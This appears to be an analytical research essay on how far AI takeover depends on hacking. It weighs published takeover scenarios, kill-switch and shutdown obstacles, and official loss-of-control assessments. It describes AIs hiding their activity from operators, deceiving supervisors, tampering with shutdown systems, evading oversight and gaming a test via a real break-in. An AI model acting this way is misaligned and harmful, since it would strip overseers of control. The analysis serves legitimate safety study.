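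Hacking to delay a human response is harder than hacking to steal because the AI has to hold up the particular people who could intervene. But it takes much less ability than decisive hacking if the delay is short and few people are in a position to act. Human teams can already cause a brief delay, as the attack on Ukraine's largest phone company showed.

### How much delay people cause themselves

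Governments are often slow without any help from a hacker, so the AI may have to cause only part of the delay.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which officials, former officials and researchers played the US president's senior security advisers. The game opened after a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. It then jumped forward a week, and the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were taking over factories.

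The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they would treat it as an act of war and try to pre-empt Chinese action around Taiwan. If a rogue AI had attacked, they would need China's help to lock down networks before the AI spread further. A government can't easily do both. Wrongly blaming China for a week could therefore delay an effective response by more than a week, because the United States might have made an enemy of a country whose help it needed.

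RAND chose the one-week gap, so it isn't evidence of how long attribution would take. In real cases, attribution came two days after the Binance theft and five days after Hugging Face disclosed its break-in.

Confusion doesn't always delay a response. The players said uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive action, even if it was disruptive. They also listed steps worth taking whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. Those steps could hurt an AI even if it had fooled everyone about its identity.

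Even after officials identify an escaped AI, the law may delay their response. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude that under current law, neither federal nor state officials in the US could quickly cut the AI's electricity. If the companies involved didn't act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. Cutting grid power would also be a weak fallback, partly because backup power kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection.

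Colgan and colleagues set out six increasingly drastic responses, from monitoring the AI to intervening in the power grid. Officials would consider the last one only after the others had failed. The others might fail because the developer was unwilling or unable to act, because its systems were compromised, or because people didn't agree quickly enough that the AI was out of control. These failures could easily happen together, because a capable AI would try to cause all of them.

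Their analysis is about a moderately dangerous AI running on identifiable computers. They think officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in a civilisational emergency. The law therefore delays a response most while the threat still looks moderate, which may be when an AI most needs the time.

Officials would also have to send the order to the right person. According to *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), they would need to know where the incident was coming from, the least disruptive way to stop it, who controlled that mechanism and how to contact them. A broader shutdown might require less precise information, but it would do more collateral damage. *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (McEachran, 2026) warns that switching off AI could disrupt daily work around the world. A government is likely to hesitate longer if more people depend on AI.

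### Options against an AI that has already spread

If the delay works and the AI spreads worldwide, the remaining options for countering it are poor. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examines three that the United States might be able to use alone and at short notice.

| Option | What it would cost | Whether it would work |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space, to damage electronics with a pulse | Wrecked power grids and communications, and possibly nuclear retaliation | Very uncertain, especially for computers inside buildings |
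| Shutting down the internet | Severe economic harm and loss of essential services | Could slow the AI's spread but wouldn't remove it |
| Releasing AI tools to fight it | The tools might escape control too | More promising than the others, but highly speculative |

The nuclear option would take a lot of weapons because each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the mainland United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Even then, a metal-sided building with no windows would weaken the pulse tenfold. The attack would look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers, and it could leave people less able to fight the AI.

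The internet has no off switch. The US government might be able to shut down the internet's address directory, because nine of the twelve organisations that run its central servers are headquartered in the United States, but Vermeer doubts that this would stop a capable AI. Physically disconnecting the whole internet would mean cutting off more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables. But disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and the most important cables could disrupt most traffic.

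A partial shutdown might be useful because people can benefit from delay too. If the AI's copies couldn't coordinate or spread, engineers would have more time to look for them, but would have to organise the search without the internet.

Vermeer describes two kinds of AI tool for fighting a rogue AI. One would spread through the same computers as the rogue AI and use up their processing power, and the other would find the rogue AI's copies and delete them. The hunting tool could openly use whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to scrounge for computing power. But the restrictions that kept the tool under human control might make it too weak to defeat the rogue AI.

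Vermeer concludes that none of these options is likely to be reliable. People might still have other ways to respond, because he deliberately left out local measures such as cutting power to particular data centres, and he thinks planning with other countries in advance could make more options available. He also assumes the AI can survive without people to maintain its hardware, so it would already have much of what it might want to gain by delaying a human response.

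The researchers who defined highly autonomous cyber-capable agents (HACCAs) are also pessimistic about removing a self-sustaining population of them spread across many countries. Cloud companies, police forces and governments with competing interests would all have to cooperate, and any group of agents they missed might rebuild the rest. Illegal online markets have similarly reappeared within months of being closed.

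The researchers think constant pressure might still keep the agents' numbers stable, as it does with cybercriminals. Early HACCAs might also fail to pay for their own computing and die out. More worryingly, the researchers say there may be little time between an AI becoming able to support itself and becoming very hard to shut down. A delay of a few weeks could matter far more in that period than before or after it.

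### How automation changes the skill required

Decisive hacking is difficult partly because soldiers and engineers can do so much without computers. As they hand more of their work to networked machines, an attacker can stop more of the opposition by disabling those machines.

Suppose an army could destroy an AI's data centres using a tenth of its strength, and a perfect cyberattack would disable everything that depends on networked machines but nothing else. If half of the army's strength depends on those machines, the attack leaves five times as much as the army needs. If 80% depends on them, it still leaves twice as much. But if 95% does, the attack leaves only half of what the army needs, and the data centres survive.

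In this example, no amount of hacking skill can save the data centres until automation passes 90%. Beyond that point, the AI needs only enough skill to disable the machines. So a society could automate for years without becoming much easier to defeat, then become far more vulnerable when it retires its last manual units. The danger would come sooner if the AI could capture the machines, because the remaining soldiers would then have to fight them. It would also come sooner if all the machines ran the same software, since one flaw might give access to them all.

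The players in RAND's exercise doubted that the US government could shut down captured vehicles, robots and other machines on a large scale. They didn't know which ones were most vulnerable, and many would come from foreign manufacturers. Some suggested building physical off switches into the machines.

Captured drones still need batteries and ammunition, and captured factories need materials, spare parts and people to repair them. Dubber and Lazar argue in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that this dependence makes a single runaway weapon more like an industrial accident than a catastrophe.

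Relying on people for deliveries and repairs matters less when hacking only has to delay a human response. A drone fleet that stops working after three days can't control a country, but it might keep soldiers away from a building until then. This reliance would also matter less if robots took over the deliveries and repairs.

### Access that an AI already has

An AI doesn't need to hack a system that people have put it in charge of. If an electricity company lets an AI run its control room, the AI could cause a blackout without finding any software flaws, though it might still have to deceive its supervisors. Tests of hacking ability therefore can't measure this danger.

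Companies and governments can limit this kind of hacking by giving each AI agent only a few permissions. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, show why this may not be enough. They analyse a hypothetical system in which a government has lawfully ordered a dangerous program to be shut down. Five AI agents help run the computers, each with a narrow job such as scheduling work or keeping essential services available. No agent can restart the program by itself from the system's normal starting state.

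Some groups of agents can restart the program, though, even when each agent does only what its own rules allow. The smallest are one pair and one trio, and any larger group that contains either can also restart it. Eight groups contain the pair, since each of the other three agents can be in or out (2³ = 8). Two more contain the trio but not the pair. So 10 of the 31 possible groups can defeat the order, and somebody who checked the agents one at a time from the normal starting state would have found no problem.

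The agents don't need to conspire, or even to have the goal of running the program. Sahoo and Shenk worked out these results by hand for one invented system, so the results don't show how common the problem is or how real AI agents would behave. One possible defence is a stop order that also covers later copies of the program and stays in force when something fails, though it would block some legitimate restarts too.

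### What has changed since 2024

The hacking skill an AI needs depends on which society it attacks and when. In 1980, an AI that could break into every computer in the world would still have faced armies, power stations and government offices that could do most of their work without computers.

AI has become far better at hacking since 2024, but this doesn't change how much skill it needs. The skill needed has probably fallen where companies and armed forces have given AI access to their internal systems.

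Preparations for a shutdown may raise the hacking skill an AI needs to delay it. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI overhauled its response system after the Hugging Face break-in and wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". An automatic shutdown would be harder to delay by confusing people, because it wouldn't have to wait for them to agree. But the shutdown system would be software, so an AI might be able to tamper with it.

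Governments have done less so far. In September 2026, California's governor asked experts to consider a kill switch but didn't require one, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. He promoted the idea when he released policy recommendations in November, according to LAist's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Members of Congress have also proposed kill switches. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warns that it is still unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would switch off and when it would be justified. If officials have to settle those questions during an emergency, an AI could gain time without hacking anything.

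## Which takeover scenarios work if AI hacks no better than skilled human teams

In AI takeover scenarios, the AI usually has several impressive skills, which makes it hard to tell how much the takeover depends on hacking. We can find out by making the AI worse at hacking and keeping the rest of the scenario the same.

This *replacement test* has three steps:

1. Mark each point in the story where the AI breaks into a computer system.
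2. Replace it with the best that skilled human teams have done, but let the AI run many such operations at once.
3. See whether humanity still permanently loses the ability to decide its own future.

For example, suppose an AI steals a billion dollars, disables every army in the world, and spends the money on robot factories. North Korea's hackers have stolen more than that, so the theft stays in the scenario. No human team has come close to disabling every army, so a wave of blackouts and phone outages lasting hours or days replaces that step. If the armies then recover and bomb the factories, the scenario fails the test.

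A takeover scenario that fails if AI hacks no better than skilled human teams might still happen, because what human hackers have done so far is only a lower bound on what hackers can do, and AI is probably already better than human teams at finding software flaws. We learn more when a scenario does work with human-level hacking, because then we can't dismiss it by pointing out how little hackers have achieved against armies and power grids.

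### A takeover by numbers

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky deliberately limits the AIs to roughly human ability, and they defeat humanity because there are so many of them.

He imagines the first AI that can do any job a person could do from a computer. Using figures from a forecasting report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he assumes that training it takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ a second. The computing power that went into training could therefore run:

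10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds of AI work, or about 300 million years

That is enough to run about 300 million copies for a year, equal to roughly 6% of the world's working-age population. If the copies earned money and spent it on more computers, there could soon be billions of copies.

At the start of the story, companies deploy these AIs throughout the economy, perhaps including on military drones. The AIs mostly behave well while they wait for an opportunity. They don't have to hack anything, because people copy them and give them access for ordinary business reasons.

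The AIs then need what Karnofsky calls a "headquarters", property where they can run servers and factories without anyone shutting them down. They might recruit human allies to rent it for them, or hack their own company's servers so that they seem to be doing their normal work while they secretly do something else.

Human teams have concealed their hacking before. The SolarWinds hackers stayed hidden for many months, and Stuxnet showed operators normal readings while it wrecked their centrifuges. Faking the output of an entire server farm would be harder, since customers would notice if they never got their results. With human-level hacking, the AIs could probably divert only part of the computing power, and would rely more on their allies.

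The AIs expand their headquarters until they can defeat everybody else. Under the replacement test, they can't do this by disabling most of the world's equipment, because human teams have only ever disabled equipment briefly or in a few places. They can still build a large army or develop extremely powerful weapons.

So Karnofsky's scenario still works if AI hacks no better than skilled human teams. Weaker hacking makes the takeover slower and easier to notice, since weapons factories are much more conspicuous than servers. Karnofsky replies that governments might see that something was wrong without understanding how serious it was, and might hesitate to attack an AI headquarters that had powerful weapons and human allies, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

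The story relies much more on the AIs cooperating against people. If half of those 300 million copies stayed loyal, they could guard the servers, look for the headquarters and design weapons for the human side. Karnofsky assumes cooperation because he is asking whether AIs could win, and he leaves why they would fight to other essays.

He also considers a world where people have been cautious and run very few AIs. A single AI hacks enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruits some allies and starts earning money, and the allies eventually run a huge number of AIs. The hacking is well within human ability. The growth is more doubtful, because an AI in hiding could probably get hundreds or thousands of accelerators but would struggle to get tens of thousands. This scenario works only if the allies can buy accelerators on a very large scale without arousing suspicion.

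### An AI that attacks everything at once

By contrast, four scenarios published in 2023 assume an AI system of about 2030 that hacks much better than people do. In one, a user asks the AI to collect facts about physics and leaves it running for weeks. Collecting information becomes the AI's overriding goal, and it starts hacking into other computers to get more.

In the scenario, the AI first takes over enough chips to run a few thousand copies of itself. The scenario's figures imply that 2,500 copies working at human speed would need about 1,000 H100s at full capacity. Renting those would cost about $26 million a year at the late November 2026 price, and an AI with human-level skill could plausibly steal that much. It would have more trouble using hacked home computers, which engineers consulted for the scenario thought would be about a thousand times less efficient. But the AI can rent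 chips instead, so this part of the scenario still works with human-level hacking.

In one week, 2,500 copies of the AI do about 48 years of work and find many unknown software flaws. This seemed much more speculative in 2023 than it does now. The AI realises that people will try to shut it down, so it attacks first, disrupting power grids, communications and defence systems.

An AI that hacks no better than skilled human teams could still attack dozens of electricity and phone companies in the same week, which would be worse than anything a state is known to have done. But in most places, people would probably get their services back within days. The AI might also have trouble preparing the attacks quickly enough, even with thousands of copies sharing the work. The hacking group Sandworm took 19 months to do this kind of work before the 2015 blackout in Ukraine.

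The armed forces could still act, and they would now know they had an enemy. In the original story, the AI then uses small drones carrying explosives to kill many world leaders. But governments have rules for replacing their leaders, and the new ones would have strong reason to destroy the AI's data centres. Even with superhuman hacking, the scenario ends with humanity in serious danger but not clearly defeated, and with human-level hacking it looks like a disaster that people would survive and learn from.

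The AI would have done better to stay hidden, make money and recruit allies, as in the plan Karnofsky describes, than to attack.

### The other scenarios

The other three scenarios from 2023 depend on hacking to very different degrees. In the one about business competition, companies hand more and more decisions to ruthless AIs. One AI designs cheap household robots with hidden weapons, and customers buy hundreds of millions of them. The AI built in its own way to control the robots, so it doesn't have to hack them.

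In another scenario, a government launches an AI cyberattack that spreads out of control. The AI infects a large share of the world's computers and phones and keeps finding new flaws whenever people try to rebuild, so people permanently lose the use of digital devices. This scenario fails the test because victims of worms written by humans have recovered, even from severe damage. Even if people did lose computers permanently, they might still have governments and armies that used paper instead, so the loss wouldn't necessarily disempower them.

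In the last of the four scenarios, terrorists steal a biological AI model and use it to create a deadly virus. Skilled human teams could plausibly steal the model. It is less certain that the biology would work, and two experts consulted for the scenario leaned towards thinking this exact plan was infeasible.

The best-known recent story is *AI 2027* (2025), by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-authors. In the worse of its two endings, an AI company racing against China lets its AI do most of the research, and the AI designs a successor loyal to the AI instead of to people. The American government trusts the successor, gives it growing authority and helps it build a robot economy. Once the successor no longer needs people, it kills them with biological weapons. The most important hack in the story is China's theft of an AI model, which a leading state might well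 be able to carry out.

A rogue-replication variant of *AI 2027* adds copies of an AI that have escaped human control. The copies could hack servers or, more easily, rent them with money extorted through ransomware. This is close to METR's replication model, and human-level hacking is enough for it. But replication alone wouldn't put the copies in control, so a takeover would still require something more.

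Hacking plays a larger part in Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (2025). An AI secretly takes control of its developer's computers, spreads copies of itself, and uses deception to help start a war between the United States and China. Engineered diseases then cause most of the deaths, while people who have sided with the AI help it build an industrial base. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, tells a story in which an AI called Sable escapes, gathers money and computing power, and releases an engineered virus. The survivors depend on AI for medical treatment and for the work that sick people can no longer do, so they build it more computers and robots.

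Weaker hacking would make both escapes riskier, but in each case the AI starts inside the company it has to fool. If it escaped, it would depend mostly on biology.

Two other kinds of takeover need hardly any hacking. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes one. People who try to seize power normally need the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. A leader with AI systems that did the same jobs and obeyed only that leader wouldn't need their cooperation. Somebody could also build secret loyalties into AI systems before a government started using them.

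*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes the slowest route. Companies and governments look after people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over those roles, institutions may gradually stop serving people, even if no AI ever attacks anyone.

| Scenario | What hacking does | Hacking skill the story assumes | What does the decisive work | With human-level hacking |
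|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, many AIs | Hides the AIs' activities and may disable equipment | About human, in vast numbers | Weapons, robots and human allies | Works, but more slowly |
| Karnofsky, few AIs | Gets the first servers | About human | Allies who buy chips, then weapons | Works if the allies can get enough chips |
| Information-gathering AI | Takes computers, then disables infrastructure and defences | Superhuman | Hacking, then drones | Fails, after great damage |
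| Ruthless companies | Very little | Superhuman, but barely used | Household robots | Works if such robots become common |
| Runaway cyberattack | Keeps people out of all digital devices | Superhuman | Hacking | Fails |
| Terrorists' virus | Steals a biological AI model | Skilled team | A pathogen | The theft works, but disempowerment is doubtful |
| *AI 2027* | Steals a model for China | Leading state | Delegated authority, robots and a pathogen | Works |
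| Rogue replication | Gets money and servers | Skilled criminals | Something beyond replication | The AI survives but doesn't take over |
| Clymer | Frees and spreads the AI | Above human | War, pathogens and human helpers | Works if the escape and the pathogens do |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Frees the AI and funds it | Above human | A pathogen, dependence on AI, and robots | Works if the escape and the pathogen do |
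| AI-assisted coup | May disrupt opponents briefly | Skilled team, or none | Loyal AI systems, troops and officials | Works, but some people keep power |
| Gradual disempowerment | Nothing | None | Delegated authority | Unchanged |

The only two stories that fail outright are the ones in which the AI has to disable its opponents by hacking. The stories aren't a fair sample of what might happen, because writers choose the plots they find most convincing. Still, most of the well-known ones would lose little if decisive hacking turned out to be impossible.

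If a dictator takes over with the help of AI, most people lose their say, but at least one human being still decides the future. A coup like this would therefore disempower humanity as a whole only if the dictator later lost control to the AI.

### What replaces hacking

Hacking is one of several ways an AI might gain a decisive strategic advantage. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, by the blogger pimpale, lists cyberweapons, drone swarms, chemical and biological weapons, social engineering, control of industry, nanotechnology, a first strike against an enemy's nuclear forces, and "unknown unknowns". Cyberweapons stand out because the attacker needs only a computer, whereas a biological weapon requires a laboratory.

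A pathogen can reach people whom a hacker can't, including soldiers with paper maps and engineers working by hand. But it also kills the people who keep the AI's power stations and data centres running. In *AI 2027*, the AI avoids this problem by building its robots first. Without robots or protected human helpers, the AI could win and then break down a few weeks later.

Robots can guard buildings and operate power stations, which software alone can't do. An AI could get robots by hacking, but in the scenarios people more often build them and put an AI in charge. The main difficulty is building enough of them. In the scenario about ruthless companies, the robots outnumber the American and Chinese armed forces by more than ten to one, which would require an enormous industry that doesn't exist yet.

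An AI can get the money, buildings and workers it lacks by persuading people. It doesn't have to be superhumanly persuasive, since ordinary fraudsters and extremists recruit people all the time. But someone who agrees to rent a warehouse might not agree to help overthrow the government, so an AI would need either a few very committed allies or many who didn't know what they were working on.

Takeover through delegated authority requires the least technical skill, because people give the AI the power it needs. Some evidence already suggests that people check AI less carefully than they should. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large international group of experts, describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from AI. They were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. In another study, doctors became about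 6% worse at finding tumours without AI after several months of using it. These are small effects in narrow tasks, far removed from giving an AI control of an army, but they show how people can lose the habit and skill of checking.

### Whether the difficulty has only moved

Assuming that an AI hacks at human level but is superhuman at everything else would be misleading, because an AI that is no better than people at hacking might also be no better at biology, engineering or persuasion. A scenario that works only if the AI has unlimited skill in biology instead of hacking still depends on an ability the AI might not have.

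We can check this by applying the same limit to every skill.

The stories that depend on pathogens then become much less certain. The two biologists consulted about the terrorists' virus thought that more feasible attacks might kill between 1% and 10% of the world's population. That would be among the worst disasters in history, but the survivors would still have governments. Clymer's story and the one by Yudkowsky and Soares both require a biological attack that is much more effective than this and succeeds on the first try.

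Karnofsky's scenario holds up better because it already assumes this limit. Hundreds of millions of competent scientists could achieve things that no human research team has, but they couldn't speed everything up equally. A cell culture takes as long to grow for a million researchers as for one, and a factory takes time to build. pimpale makes a related point that weapons may need physical experiments and a lot of energy as well as clever designers. Slower progress also gives rival AI projects time to keep up, so no single AI gets far enough ahead to dominate the rest.

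Limiting AI to the hacking ability of skilled human teams barely affects the coup and gradual disempowerment scenarios. They depend on many reliable AI workers and on people choosing to give those workers important jobs. The same is partly true of *AI 2027*, since a government that wants to beat China gives the AI its robots and its authority.

Without decisive hacking, takeover by pathogens or secret robot armies would require the AI to solve another technical problem, which may be as hard or harder. Takeover through delegated authority depends instead on people choosing to hand over that authority. An AI can't make a government trust it merely by being good at its job, but companies and governments already have strong commercial and military reasons to give capable AI more to do. Getting people to delegate therefore seems much easier than getting into every army's isolated networks.

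Takeover routes that need little hacking give people more time to respond. Handing over an economy or an army takes years, and people can reverse a bad decision during most of that period. A successful sudden attack would allow no such correction. People would use the extra time only if they noticed the danger and could stop without falling too far behind competitors who carried on.

### RAND's study of human extinction

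RAND tested some of these substitutes in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They assessed whether an AI could kill everyone and set aside whether it would want to.

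They looked at nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate warming of the climate.

Nuclear war came closest to supporting the hypothesis. Even if an AI could launch all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, the team thought some people would probably survive the explosions, the radiation and the cold that followed, because people are too numerous and widespread, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the farmland. The team considered three ways AI might lead to nuclear war: a government could give an AI a role in launch decisions, an AI could deceive leaders, or an AI could take control of the weapons without permission. Only the last clearly requires hacking past the barriers around nuclear command.

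The RAND researchers were more worried about pathogens, though a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. They thought a combination of pathogens could in principle come close to killing everyone it reached. The AI would then have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, which quotes the study at length, the researchers couldn't determine whether this was a likely extinction risk but couldn't rule it out.

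The team thought ordinary climate change wouldn't kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases warm the planet far more than carbon dioxide does, and a few hundred million tonnes of them could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The team accepted this as an extinction threat that might disprove their hypothesis. They were less sure what AI would contribute, since the hard part would be making that much gas without being stopped.

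The study found that an AI would need four things to cause extinction in any of these ways:

- the goal of causing human extinction
- control over important physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to keep running without human maintainers
- the ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection for long enough

Hacking might help an AI control physical systems and avoid detection, but it can't supply a workforce to maintain the AI's machines after everyone is dead. The team concluded that an AI would fail unless it met all four requirements, though they thought someone could plausibly create an AI that did, perhaps by accident.

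### Losing control first

Critics from an organisation that studies existential risk replied that RAND had asked the wrong question. They argued that conquerors usually gain control by showing enough strength to make resistance seem pointless, rather than by killing everyone in a territory first. An AI that had already taken control could cause extinction later, by any method and at any speed, because nobody could stop it.

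One example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, after which the Netherlands surrendered. The bombing killed about 1,150 people in a country of about nine million, or roughly one in every 8,000.

The critics are right that disempowerment requires far less killing than extinction does. It also requires fewer of the items on RAND's list. An AI that wanted to rule wouldn't need to aim for extinction, and it could rely on the people it ruled to maintain it. It would still need control over physical systems and the ability to persuade or deceive.

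The Dutch example applies less well to an AI that can only hack. Germany already had troops fighting in the country and aircraft ready to bomb more cities. The Dutch surrendered to an army that could occupy them, which an AI without robots or allies couldn't do. Five years later, other countries freed the Netherlands. To make humanity's loss of control permanent, the AI would have to make sure that no such rescuers remained anywhere in the world.

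The critics also asked why a very capable AI would confine itself to three methods that RAND had thought of. This is a reasonable objection to any claim that AI can't cause extinction, but it is harder to use as evidence that AI could, since we can't estimate the difficulty of a method that nobody has described. Vermeer concluded that it wasn't absurd to think AI might one day kill everyone, but that doing so would be immensely difficult and couldn't happen by accident.

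### What official reports say about sufficient abilities

Several official reports have tried to list the abilities an AI would need to escape human control permanently. None specifies how much hacking skill the AI would need, and their experts don't agree on which combination of abilities would be enough.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names seven relevant abilities: acting and planning independently, deception, understanding what people think, awareness of its own situation, evading oversight, persuasion, and copying itself. It doesn't list hacking separately, but it mentions that an AI might use offensive abilities to stop people from regaining control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar list that also includes cyberattacks, getting money and computing power, and doing AI research.

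Both reports conclude that current AI systems aren't capable enough, but the Singapore report cites the international report for this judgement, as does Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). The judgement comes mostly from one assessment, published in February 2026, so it matters how well its reasons have held up since then.

AI agents used to fail reliably at longer tasks. That is no longer true of tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. By July, models were regularly completing The Last Ones, AISI's 20-hour simulated attack. But nobody has shown an agent pursuing a secret plan for months, which most takeover scenarios require.

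Another reason was that AI had kept itself running only in certain laboratory tests. The report cited models' trouble with identity checks, but its test results came from models that are now far out of date. The Singapore paper describes agents that earn cryptocurrency to pay for their own operation, and mentions credible fears that some AI systems could soon behave like an invasive species on the internet. This reason is now weaker, but it hasn't disappeared, because paying for its own operation is easier for an AI than surviving a determined search.

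The report also said that when models tried to undermine oversight, they usually failed in basic ways or got caught. That is still partly true, since Hugging Face caught OpenAI's models. But according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the break-in combined a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. Those are essentially the three conditions the February report had said a loss of control would require. The panel, which the UN General Assembly set up, said this had happened "in a real system, not a laboratory". The models were trying to get the answers to a test, though, and the panel didn't predict a severe loss of control.

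Academic reviews have trouble keeping up as well. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, examined 19 studies, but covered systems only up to mid-2025, before any of the break-ins described above. They rated the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence and doesn't mean the risk is small. They rated the evidence on self-copying "speculative", because one study supported it and one pointed against it.

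Uuk and colleagues also disagree with the international report about how far AI understands its own situation. The report says leading models are starting to show this understanding reliably, while Uuk and colleagues think the evidence is slightly against it, partly because a model might answer questions about itself from memory. If experts can't agree on whether models have an ability, they are unlikely to agree soon on how much of it would be enough.

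The overall judgement still looks right for a sudden takeover, though some of the reasons for it no longer do. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that an AI would need more ability if safeguards improved.

These assessments mostly concern AI systems that actively resist control. The February report treats the slower loss of control through overreliance separately, and Uuk and colleagues exclude it, so we can't infer from their conclusions how close we are to gradual disempowerment. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, a government could rely on AI for its forecasts, budgets and orders until no official could do those jobs or tell when the results were wrong. There might then be nobody in charge, and a test of the AI's hacking ability would have given no warning.
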